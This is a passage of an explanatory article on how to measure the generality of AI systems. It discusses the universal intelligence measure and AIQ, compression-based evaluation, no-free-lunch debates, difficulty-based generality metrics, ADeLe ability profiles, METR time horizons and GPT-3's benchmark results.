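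The made-up test of ten tasks had the same weakness, since replacing just one text task with a board game put AlphaZero ahead of GPT-3. The universal measure includes every task, so nobody can skew the results by leaving some out, but the choice of language used to describe the tasks can skew them just as much.

The choice of language affects prediction much less than it affects action. Leike and Hutter point out that for a predictor that uses simplicity weights, a different language changes the number of errors on a predictable sequence only by a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, so it can recover from an unhelpful starting point. But an agent that avoids an action because it expects a disaster may never find out that the action was safe.

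### The AIQ test

Even with a fixed language, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment means trying shorter candidates, and no general method can tell whether a candidate will ever finish. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) suggested replacing the weights with the Speed Prior, which favours environments that a computer can simulate quickly over those with short descriptions.

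In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) sampled tasks instead of summing over all of them. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates random programs, uses each as an environment and averages the rewards that an agent collects. If the generator chooses bits at random, each extra bit makes a particular program half as likely to come up, so the average needs no explicit weights.

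The test's environments are programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction for random numbers. In each round the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes two symbols, a reward (rescaled to between −100 and +100) and an observation. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a round. It runs each remaining program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

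Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs:

- Random chose its actions at random.
- Freq tracked the average reward of each action and ignored the observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) were three versions of a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action in each situation.
- MC-AIXI was a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

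After 100,000 rounds per environment, the scores rose in the order of this list, as Legg and Veness had expected. With fewer rounds, all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. The results were similar when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation.

This is encouraging evidence that the choice of language need not ruin the measure in practice, but it is limited, as they recognised, because every version used BF. They also judged the test by whether it reproduced an order they already believed in, which doesn't show whether it would rank very different systems correctly. They didn't test a chess engine or a language model. Their agents all learned from nothing in small worlds of abstract symbols, where knowledge of chess or English would have been of little use.

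José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado's C-test, an older relative of AIQ, tests only prediction, not action. The test-taker sees a sequence such as a, d, g, j and predicts the next letter, here m. Each question's complexity is computable because the measure also takes running time into account, but calculating it is slow. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. They also object that the test leaves out exploration, because the answers don't affect what comes next.

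### Text prediction as compression

A language model's training task has no actions either, and its loss is directly connected to short descriptions. Any predictor can be used to store a text in fewer bits without losing anything, usually through arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on.

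Suppose a model gives three tokens in a row the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The range shrinks to 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1/16 of its original width, and it takes about 4 bits to specify a number inside it. Someone with the same model can read the number, make the same divisions and recover the text. A token with probability p therefore adds about −log₂ p bits. This is the training loss in base 2, so a model with a lower loss on a text compresses it into fewer bits.

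Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of AI in 1999. Legg and Hutter discuss this idea and the objection that a powerful compressor would not necessarily become a general-purpose AI. They add that a young child knows a lot about acting in the world, but this knowledge would hardly help to compress an encyclopedia.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, checked how closely compression tracks benchmark scores. They compared 31 publicly available language models on 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters or more of related text, from web pages, GitHub code and mathematical papers. They chose recent texts so the models were less likely to have trained on them.

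Models divide text into tokens differently, so Huang and colleagues measured the loss in bits per character, as Gwern did. They gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because a longer context makes prediction easier.

In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95, which means a falling straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. The pattern held across models of different sizes, from different companies and trained on different data.

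*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later found a logarithmic rather than linear relation between coding ability and bits per character, so going from 0.8 to 0.4 bits brings the same gain in score as going from 0.4 to 0.2. To make the comparison fairer, the study used new code from GitHub and briefly trained the models in a uniform way before testing them. Over a small range, a logarithmic curve looks almost straight, so the two results may conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

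These studies support compression as a good check on similar language models that takes little compute, but they are much weaker support for it as a measure of generality. All the benchmarks consist of text, and Huang and colleagues matched each group of them to text from the same field. They also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are noisy, and chose models that had not been fine-tuned, because a model fine-tuned to answer questions no longer predicts arbitrary text well. The measurement therefore misses much of what current models learn after their first stage of training.

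People can't be on the straight line, either. If they were, those who predicted text worse than GPT-2 small in the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues would also do worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks, which is hard to believe.

Bits per character also leave out the size of the model. Decompressing a text requires the model's parameters, and 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes. Huang and colleagues' largest text had 131 million characters, or roughly 0.13 gigabytes. They correctly argue that the model's size becomes negligible if the same model compresses enough text. But their figure measures how well a trained model predicts, whereas Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of the whole program.

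### Whether any system can be general

Some critics think it is misguided to look for a measure of generality because no system is general. Their mathematical argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that if all possible problems are equally likely, every optimisation method has the same average performance, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

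Suppose a predictor sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and guesses the fourth. There are 16 such sequences. Each of the eight possible beginnings has two continuations, one ending in 0 and one in 1, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly 8 of the 16. After 0, 1, 0, a predictor that continues the pattern with 1 therefore does no better, averaged equally over all 16 sequences, than one that guesses 0.

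A predictor can do better than chance when some sequences are more likely than others. If 0101 comes up nine times as often as 0100, the predictor that continues the pattern is right 90% of the time after 0, 1, 0. Legg and Hutter made this point in reply to critics who said that the no-free-lunch theorems made universal intelligence impossible. Their weights favour simple environments, so the theorems' assumption of equal likelihood does not hold. They accepted that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can do, but knew of none.

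Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and machine learning researcher, has used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against the idea of AGI (artificial general intelligence), taken as a system that is good at everything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that an argument about the word "general" doesn't settle what machines can do. He thinks someone could build a machine that pursues goals with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann, and that it would be dangerous whether or not it counted as general. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the theorems that such machines are impossible, but it doesn't help us measure generality, because we still need to say which tasks count.

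Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argues that human intelligence is specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, publicly disagreed, accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. In their view, brains are general in the way that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) is, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

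LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that with the resources they do have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. The paper's main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is excellent by human standards but much weaker than an ordinary chess program.

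Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction. A yes-or-no rule based on ten binary features has to cover 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of 1,024 answers, which any learner could only memorise, so failing to find a pattern in them is no evidence that a learner is narrow.

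Carlsen's weakness against computers is also irrelevant, because it shows that he is less capable at chess than a program, while his generality depends on how many other things he can do or learn. The chess program can't do or learn any of them. Legg and Veness mention an experiment that is better evidence for LeCun's side, in which people did no better than a simple learning program in small, randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit programs better than people. Human abilities seem to fit some kinds of structure more than others, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score very high on their own measure.

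Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources make Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible". They reason that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a specialist will outperform it. This argument works when the tasks have nothing in common, but when they overlap, what a system learns for one can help with another, as GPT-3's training on text helped it to translate and to answer questions. A measure can also rank systems even if none can reach its maximum score.

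The no-free-lunch argument says that no system can beat any other when performance is averaged over all possible tasks with equal weights. It doesn't apply when the tasks share a structure, as tasks in the physical world or in human work do. One system can then be more general than another, but only relative to a particular set of tasks and weights. Leike and Hutter's result shows how much those weights can matter.

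Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in human abilities. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to François Chollet's approach, covered in a later section. This avoids scoring systems on an endless list of skills they already have. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and two people who choose different tasks may rank the same systems in opposite orders.

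## Separating breadth from strength by task difficulty

Any list of important tasks contains easy and hard ones, and an average score doesn't show which ones a system solved. Two systems can each pass half of a test, one by solving all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, and the other by solving some of each. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed sorting tasks by difficulty before comparing systems. They define a system as fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. By this definition, an assistant that can do every simple task but nothing harder is more general than a chess engine that can't alphabetize a list.

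### Agent characteristic curves

The measure starts from an agent characteristic curve, which plots one system's success rate against task difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain why they need it with two made-up agents that take six tasks of four questions each. Both agents answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly. Agent A gets at least one question right on every task, while agent B gets 15 of the 16 questions right across four tasks and none right on the other two. A's scores vary less from task to task, so A looks more general by that standard.

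The order reverses once we know how hard the questions are. B does well on the easy questions and fails on the hardest. A fails some questions at every level of difficulty because it can never do one type of question. Grouping the questions by type instead of by task would also have exposed this gap, but only if someone had known the right types in advance. Sorting by difficulty shows that there is a gap even if nobody knows the types.

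Two numbers summarise the curve. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

first moment M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve from difficulty 0 upwards. The first moment weights that area by difficulty, so it grows when successes move from easy tasks to hard ones. A system that succeeds on every task up to difficulty Ψ and fails every harder one has a first moment of Ψ²/2. Its spread is therefore zero and its generality is infinite. Any other curve with the same area includes some successes at difficulties above Ψ, which makes the spread positive.

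If success never rises with difficulty, we can interpret the formula by assuming that each kind of task has a breaking point, a difficulty up to which the system always succeeds and beyond which it always fails. The success rate at difficulty h is then the share of breaking points above h, capability is the average of the breaking points, and spread is their standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for curves shaped by a normal distribution. A system is general in this sense if it breaks down at about the same difficulty on every kind of task.

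A system's capability and generality don't depend on how other systems perform, as long as the difficulty scale doesn't. A general factor does, because researchers calculate it from the scores of a whole population. Adding a thousand copies of one odd program to the population, which is easy with software, may change the general factor completely, but the capability and generality of the other programs would stay the same.

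### A game engine and two text predictors

Idealised versions of AlphaZero's chess network and GPT-3 can illustrate the measure. Suppose a test covers ten equally weighted domains, one of which is chess, and difficulty runs from 0 to 10 in each. The idealised chess network solves every chess task and nothing else, so its success rate is 0.1 at every difficulty. Its capability is 0.1 × 10 = 1, its first moment is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and its spread is √(2 × 5 − 1²) = 3. The breaking points give the same result. One is 10 and the other nine are 0, so their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 3.

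An ideal text predictor solves every task in all ten domains up to difficulty 1 and none harder. Its capability is also 1, but its first moment is only 0.5, so its spread is √(1 − 1) = 0.

GPT-3 often failed even the easiest discount problems in the study by Casares and colleagues, so its success-rate curve would start well below 1. Suppose a noisy predictor's success rate falls in a straight line from 0.5 at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 4. The area under this line is again 1, the first moment is 1.33, and the spread is √(2.67 − 1) = 1.29.

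| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine, one domain in ten | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Ideal text predictor | 1 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Noisy text predictor | 1 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Game engine, half the weight on its domain | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Game engine, all the weight on its domain | 10 | 0 | Unlimited |

If the tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels, the first three systems all score 10% on average, but the measure ranks them in the order most people would expect.

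The last two rows show how much the scores still depend on the choice of domains. If chess gets half the weight of the test, the engine's success rate is 0.5 throughout, its capability rises to 5 and its generality falls to 0.20. If the test contains only chess, the engine becomes perfectly general. So 1/S measures generality only over a given set of tasks, and a narrow set can make any specialist look general. As chess gains weight, the engine's spread rises until chess has half the weight, then falls. At nine tenths it is 3, the same as at one tenth.

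The curve also doesn't show which tasks the system failed. A program with a 10% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the domain, has exactly the same curve as the engine, which is excellent at chess and useless elsewhere. The two therefore get the same capability and generality. To tell them apart, we would have to draw a separate curve for each domain, so we would still have to choose the domains.

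Spread has the same units as difficulty, so a scale that runs to 100 instead of 10 makes every generality ten times smaller. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised generality between −1 and +1. It is +1 for a clean step, 0 for a flat curve like the engine's, and −1 for a system that succeeds only on the hardest tasks. On the ten-point scale, that last system would have a spread of 4.24 at a capability of 1. The printed formula takes the square root of a negative number for any system that does better than a flat curve, so presumably the root should be taken of the absolute value and the sign restored afterwards. Calculated this way, the noisy predictor's normalised generality is 0.90.

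Normalising is an improvement, because the engine's generality is then 0 whether chess has a tenth or half of the weight. But the normalised figure depends on where the difficulty scale ends. The noisy predictor never succeeds above difficulty 4, yet its normalised generality would be 0.67 instead of 0.90 if the test had stopped there.

### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated both numbers for a wide range of existing test results and one new maze experiment. The table shows the average normalised generality for each and its correlation with capability.

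| Test | Who took it | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Chess, Reykjavik 2005 | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Chess, Leiden 2015 | 9 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
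| Atari games, compared with a human | 23 programs and a human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games, by rank | 23 programs and a human | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Other video games | 23 programs | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The letter series come from the C-test, an older test related to AIQ, and each sequence's difficulty is measured by its complexity. Two of the twelve programs were built on arithmetic progressions. They solved some very difficult sequences and had a capability between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed simple sequences that followed another kind of pattern. Programs that always answered with the same letter had low capability and usually low generality. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs to fit examples and was not designed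 for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both measures.

The letter series are good evidence that the measure can detect specialisation, because it used no information about which sequences were arithmetic progressions, and its difficulty scale came from computation theory rather than from test results. Among the humans, more capable people also tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

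In the object recognition test, people and macaques saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. Six image-recognition networks did the same task. Humans had both the highest capability and the highest generality, followed by one version of the GoogLeNet network. People and monkeys always scored above 0.6 on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks did. The correlation of 0.92 between generality and capability is less informative than it looks because it rests on only eight groups and a narrow range of difficulty. Within that range, a capable group's curve stayed high almost to the end and then dropped, which looks like a clean step.

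For chess, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used each opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. A program is general if it beats everyone below some strength and loses to everyone above it. At the Leiden tournament, no low-ranked program beat a high-ranked one. At Reykjavik, the winner, Zappa, won every game except a draw with the last-placed program, which lost all its other games. The paper therefore describes Leiden as the more general tournament, but its table gives Leiden a generality of 0.41 and Reykjavik 0.73. The table's two figures for Leiden are identical to those for the letter series, so they may be a copying error.

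According to Spearman's law of diminishing returns, an old idea in psychology, the scores of more able people on different tests correlate less strongly than those of less able people, as if ability became more specialised at the top. If the law held for the new measure, generality would fall as capability rose. But only three of the paper's 13 correlations between capability and generality are negative, and only one of those is sizeable, −0.32 for a set of programs that classify flowers. Most of the positive ones are close to zero, so the data show that the two properties are largely independent.

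Hernández-Orallo and colleagues included no language models in their study. They mention large language models only in passing, as "reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks", which is close to the ideal text predictor. They also cite DeepMind's series from AlphaGo to MuZero as a case where both capability and generality increased.

### Choosing a scale of difficulty

This method depends on a difficulty scale, and there are two main ways to get one. An intrinsic scale uses a property of the task, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember. An extrinsic scale uses the results of other systems, so a game is hard if most programs do badly at it.

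Extrinsic scales are easier to build, but they inflate measured generality. If difficulty is defined by how few systems succeed, a typical system will succeed mostly on easy tasks because of how the scale was made. Apart from the doubtful Leiden figure, all the results with extrinsic scales lie between 0.73 and 0.91, while the people, animals and networks measured on intrinsic scales averaged between 0.28 and 0.54. So the table doesn't show that video-game programs are more general than people solving mazes.

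Different intrinsic scales can also lead to different conclusions about the same set of answers. In the flower data, 419 programs had to sort 150 irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first called a flower difficult if many of its ten most similar neighbours belonged to other species. On this scale, the most capable program was a neural network, and more capable programs tended to be less general. The researchers then measured difficulty by how many yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. On this second scale, the most capable program was a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, and the correlation between capability and generality changed from −0.32 to 0.11.

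Even if everyone agrees on which tasks are harder, measured capability depends on the distances between them on the difficulty scale. Suppose system X does every task up to difficulty 2, and system Y does half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 5. X has a capability of 2 and Y has 2.5. If we compress the stretch from 2 to 5 into one unit, keeping the tasks in the same order, X still has 2 but Y falls to 1.5, so X is now the more capable system. Only a spread of zero stays the same under every such change, because a system that does every task up to some difficulty and none above it will still do so on the new scale.

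Comparing AlphaZero with GPT-3 would require one difficulty scale for both chess positions and emails, and it's hard to find one that is fair to both systems. Human success rates and the amount of computation needed can rank tasks differently, as ten-digit multiplication showed. A machine whose strengths differ from ours will have a ragged curve on a human scale, as people may on a scale made for machines. Human scales make sense for measuring how well a system can take over human work, but less sense as a neutral measure of minds in general. The 2021 paper suggests that a universal measure of difficulty, which would serve that second purpose, may be possible.

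### Generality as a replacement for intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to measure the generality of language models instead of testing them for intelligence. They say intelligence tests assume that a good system should do many different tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only the assumption of generality.

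Their evidence against intelligence tests is that a model with a higher score on the ARC-AGI puzzles doesn't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The puzzle scores also don't follow the same trend as results on everyday tasks such as picking out names from a text. This is a reasonable objection to using puzzles to measure usefulness, but it is also a problem for their alternative. If scores on different tasks don't rise and fall together, a model's average depends heavily on which tasks are included.

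They use a thought experiment to support separating the three assumptions. Three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports, one trains it only for handball and badminton, assuming they are representative, and one looks for a general "athletic intelligence". The robot trained for two sports fails at polo, while the one trained for all three succeeds. But its engineer knew that polo was on the list. If a fourth sport that nobody had thought of were added, this engineer would be in the same position as the one who left out polo.

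A mathematical argument for testing on many tasks is that using n tasks instead of one tightens a standard bound on the error by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty about performance on further tasks would be about a tenth as large. This holds only if the further tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so someone still has to choose that distribution.

Dhar and colleagues also give two conflicting definitions of generality. They first define it as average performance over all tasks, which gives the game engine and both text predictors a score of 0.1. They later argue, correctly, that an average can't be enough because systems with the same average may fail on very different tasks, and they define generality as 1/S instead.

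They attribute the second definition to the 2021 paper, but they print a different formula for the spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. For a system that does everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond, h̄ is c/2 and the formula gives S² = c³/12, whereas the original gives 0. The spread therefore grows as the system improves. At c = 1 the generality is 3.46, and at c = 10 it is 0.11. On the same ten-point scale the chess engine gets 0.35, which makes it three times as general as a system that can do everything.

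The printed formula has another defect. It measures how far the difficulties of the solved tasks lie from their own average, so a model that solves only the tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 gets the same result as one that solves only those between 0 and 1. In the original method, these are respectively the worst and best possible curves for a capability of 1. Dhar and colleagues' argument for looking at the whole curve doesn't depend on this formula, but anyone calculating generality should use the 2021 version.

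Even with the correct formula, generality has to be reported alongside capability, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do. A program that can do only the most trivial tasks in every domain has a spread near zero and so a very high generality. Developers who targeted generality alone could therefore raise it by making their systems worse at everything hard.

### Rating tasks for the demands they make

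A single difficulty scale doesn't show why a task is hard. A question about contract law may need little arithmetic but a lot of specialised knowledge, while a logic puzzle may need no such knowledge. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the 2021 measure, replaced the single scale with 18 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They call their method and its collection of rated questions ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

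Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding what other people believe. Five cover kinds of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

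Each of the 18 scales measures one demand and runs from 0, for a question that doesn't make that demand, to 5 or more. A rubric describes each level and gives three example questions for it. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed to set the levels so that roughly one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond to about elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. These are rules of thumb, and no one tested the questions on thousands of people.

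A common way to make tests harder is to make each exercise longer. If an exercise consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right, more people will fail it than would fail a single addition, though none of the sums is harder. ADeLe has a separate scale for working time, so it gives the longer exercise a higher rating for time but the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

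People would need far too long to rate every question, so GPT-4o did it. For each rating, it read the rubric, reasoned step by step and assigned a level. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 of these cases themselves and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The check would have been stronger if the human raters had not worked on the project.

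Researchers can use the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they do. The ADeLe Team, in a 2026 note, compared 14 benchmarks by the overlap between the abilities their designers say they measure and those they do measure. SciBench had the most overlap, at 40%, and nine of the 14 had none. A civil service examination, for example, is supposed to test logical reasoning but also requires a good deal of knowledge and other skills, so a model can fail it without being bad at logic. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests require very different amounts of reasoning.

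### Ability profiles

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues draw its characteristic curve, which shows how often the model succeeds at each level of difficulty. They use only questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, so that a failure is more likely to be due to a lack of that ability. They fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the results and take the model's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this level was 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

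The result depends much less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would bring that average below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability of 4.3. Swapping some questions for others reversed the ranking in the made-up ten-task test, but here it changes only the number of questions at some levels. The curve stays the same, provided the ratings capture everything that makes a question hard.

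The 18 abilities form a profile. Suppose a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model exceeds the demand on three scales but will probably fail, because it falls two levels short on the second. An average of the abilities would not show this shortfall.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models. Two of them, OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002, were trained only to predict text, and they got 10% and 16% of the questions right. OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, got 84%. The two older models had very low abilities on every scale, but they often repeated a question instead of answering it, so their profiles partly reflect how they respond to this kind of prompt.

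Among the newer models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason at length did better in logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and working out what people think, though the last result rests on only about 300 questions. Small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model kept much of its advantage in logic but had less knowledge.

Some of the curves were steep and others almost flat. For attention, and for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, models nearly always succeeded on questions with low ratings and failed on those with high ones. For the social sciences and humanities, the rating was a much weaker predictor of success. In the 2021 paper's terms, a model is more general within the first two areas than within the last. A rating for "social sciences" may cover too many subjects, from history to art, for one level to describe.

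ADeLe has no formula for combining its 18 abilities into one measure of breadth. A flat profile suggests that a system's abilities are even, but the shape depends on which scales the researchers chose. Splitting logical reasoning into five scales instead of one would change how jagged a profile looks. The battery also contains only text, with no navigation or real interaction. AlphaZero's chess network couldn't answer any of its questions, so it would score zero on every ability.

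### Predicting success on new tasks

A profile is more useful if it helps predict how the model will do on tasks it has not yet tried. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, which uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with a Llama model they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler predictor that used averages of numerical word representations.

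The score in the table is the AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. Each figure is an average over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

| Predictor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
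|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama, although their predictor took four seconds to train and Llama took 300 hours. The ratings had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the simpler text-based predictor did no better than chance, apparently because its features reflected which benchmark a question came from rather than how hard it was. On new benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from the ratings were off by about four percentage points on average, compared with twelve for Llama.

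These results are the best argument for ADeLe. People designed the scales and could have chosen others, but the scales carry over to material the predictor has never seen, which purely arbitrary labels wouldn't do. Still, a score of 0.75 means that one comparison in four is wrong. The reasoning models were among the hardest to predict, and o1's score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

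Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUROC, not the share of correct predictions. The AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama on new questions from known tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks.

*Nature* published the study in 2026, but its models are much older than the leading ones of that year. Even o1 answered many level-5 questions correctly, so its abilities lie partly beyond the range of the questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which raters would apply only to questions already rated 5 or above. Almost everyone might fail such questions, which would make it hard to check the ratings against people. The ADeLe Team has called for new versions because models have advanced so quickly. Microsoft mentions that GPT-5 improved on standard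 models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no scores for it. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of benchmark questions, which makes testing cheaper.

### Human working time as difficulty

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. The time horizon corresponds to the ability in ADeLe, and the ADeLe Team notes that METR's idea closely resembles their own scale for working time.

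On METR's original set of tasks, which it has since revised, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was only 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, so together they are enough to recover it. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/289)^k)

where t is the length of the task in minutes and 289 minutes is the 50% horizon. For p to equal 0.8 at 27 minutes, (27/289)^k has to be 0.25, so k = log 4 / log(289/27) = 0.585. Each time a task gets twice as long, the odds of failure rise by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.585, which is 1.5. Near the middle of the curve, this costs the model about ten percentage points per doubling.

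| Length of task for a person | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

This decline is very gradual. With difficulty counted in doublings of time, the 2021 measure gives the curve a spread of about 4.5 doublings, a factor of roughly 22. Breaking points within one standard deviation of the 50% horizon range from 13 minutes to more than 100 hours. If we count difficulty in minutes instead, the curve falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite, and the measure gives no value for capability or generality.

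Long tasks offer more chances to make a mistake, as in janus's example of a task with 100 steps, which may explain part of the decline. But if the model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and the actual figure was 27. So length explains only part of a task's difficulty for the model, which must find some short tasks hard and some long ones manageable. Errors in the estimates of human working time would also flatten the curve.

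Measuring difficulty only by the time a task takes a person is a weakness, because tasks can be demanding in different ways, which is why ADeLe uses 18 scales. Copying out a thousand addresses takes all day but needs very little thought, while nearly everyone may fail at a short proof. The ADeLe Team argues that time explains and predicts much less alone than combined with the other scales.

METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where it is practical to time people and check results automatically. The horizon therefore mainly measures capability in one large field. A model that could only write software would have almost the same horizon as one that wrote software equally well and could also draft contracts and plan a journey, just as a chess engine would appear perfectly general if it were tested only on chess.

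## Broad benchmarks from GPT-3 onward

The simplest way to avoid mistaking a specialized model for a general one is to test it on many kinds of tasks and average the scores. This method requires no difficulty scale or agreed definition of intelligence. Developers have relied on it since 2020 to show how broad their language models are.

### What OpenAI tested GPT-3 on

Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 on dozens of existing tests and several new ones, sorted into nine categories. They plotted the average of 42 accuracy scores against model size, but warned readers not to treat that average as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark". The individual results show why. The table lists a few of them, all from prompts that contained worked examples.

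| Test | Task | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 92.0% | 94.8%, best fine-tuned model |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 71.2% | 60.5%, a model fine-tuned to do this |
| SAT analogies | Find the pair of words with the same relationship | 65.2% | 57%, average college applicant |
| WiC | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |
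| RACE-h | Answer questions from high-school English exams | 46.8% | 90.0%, best fine-tuned model |
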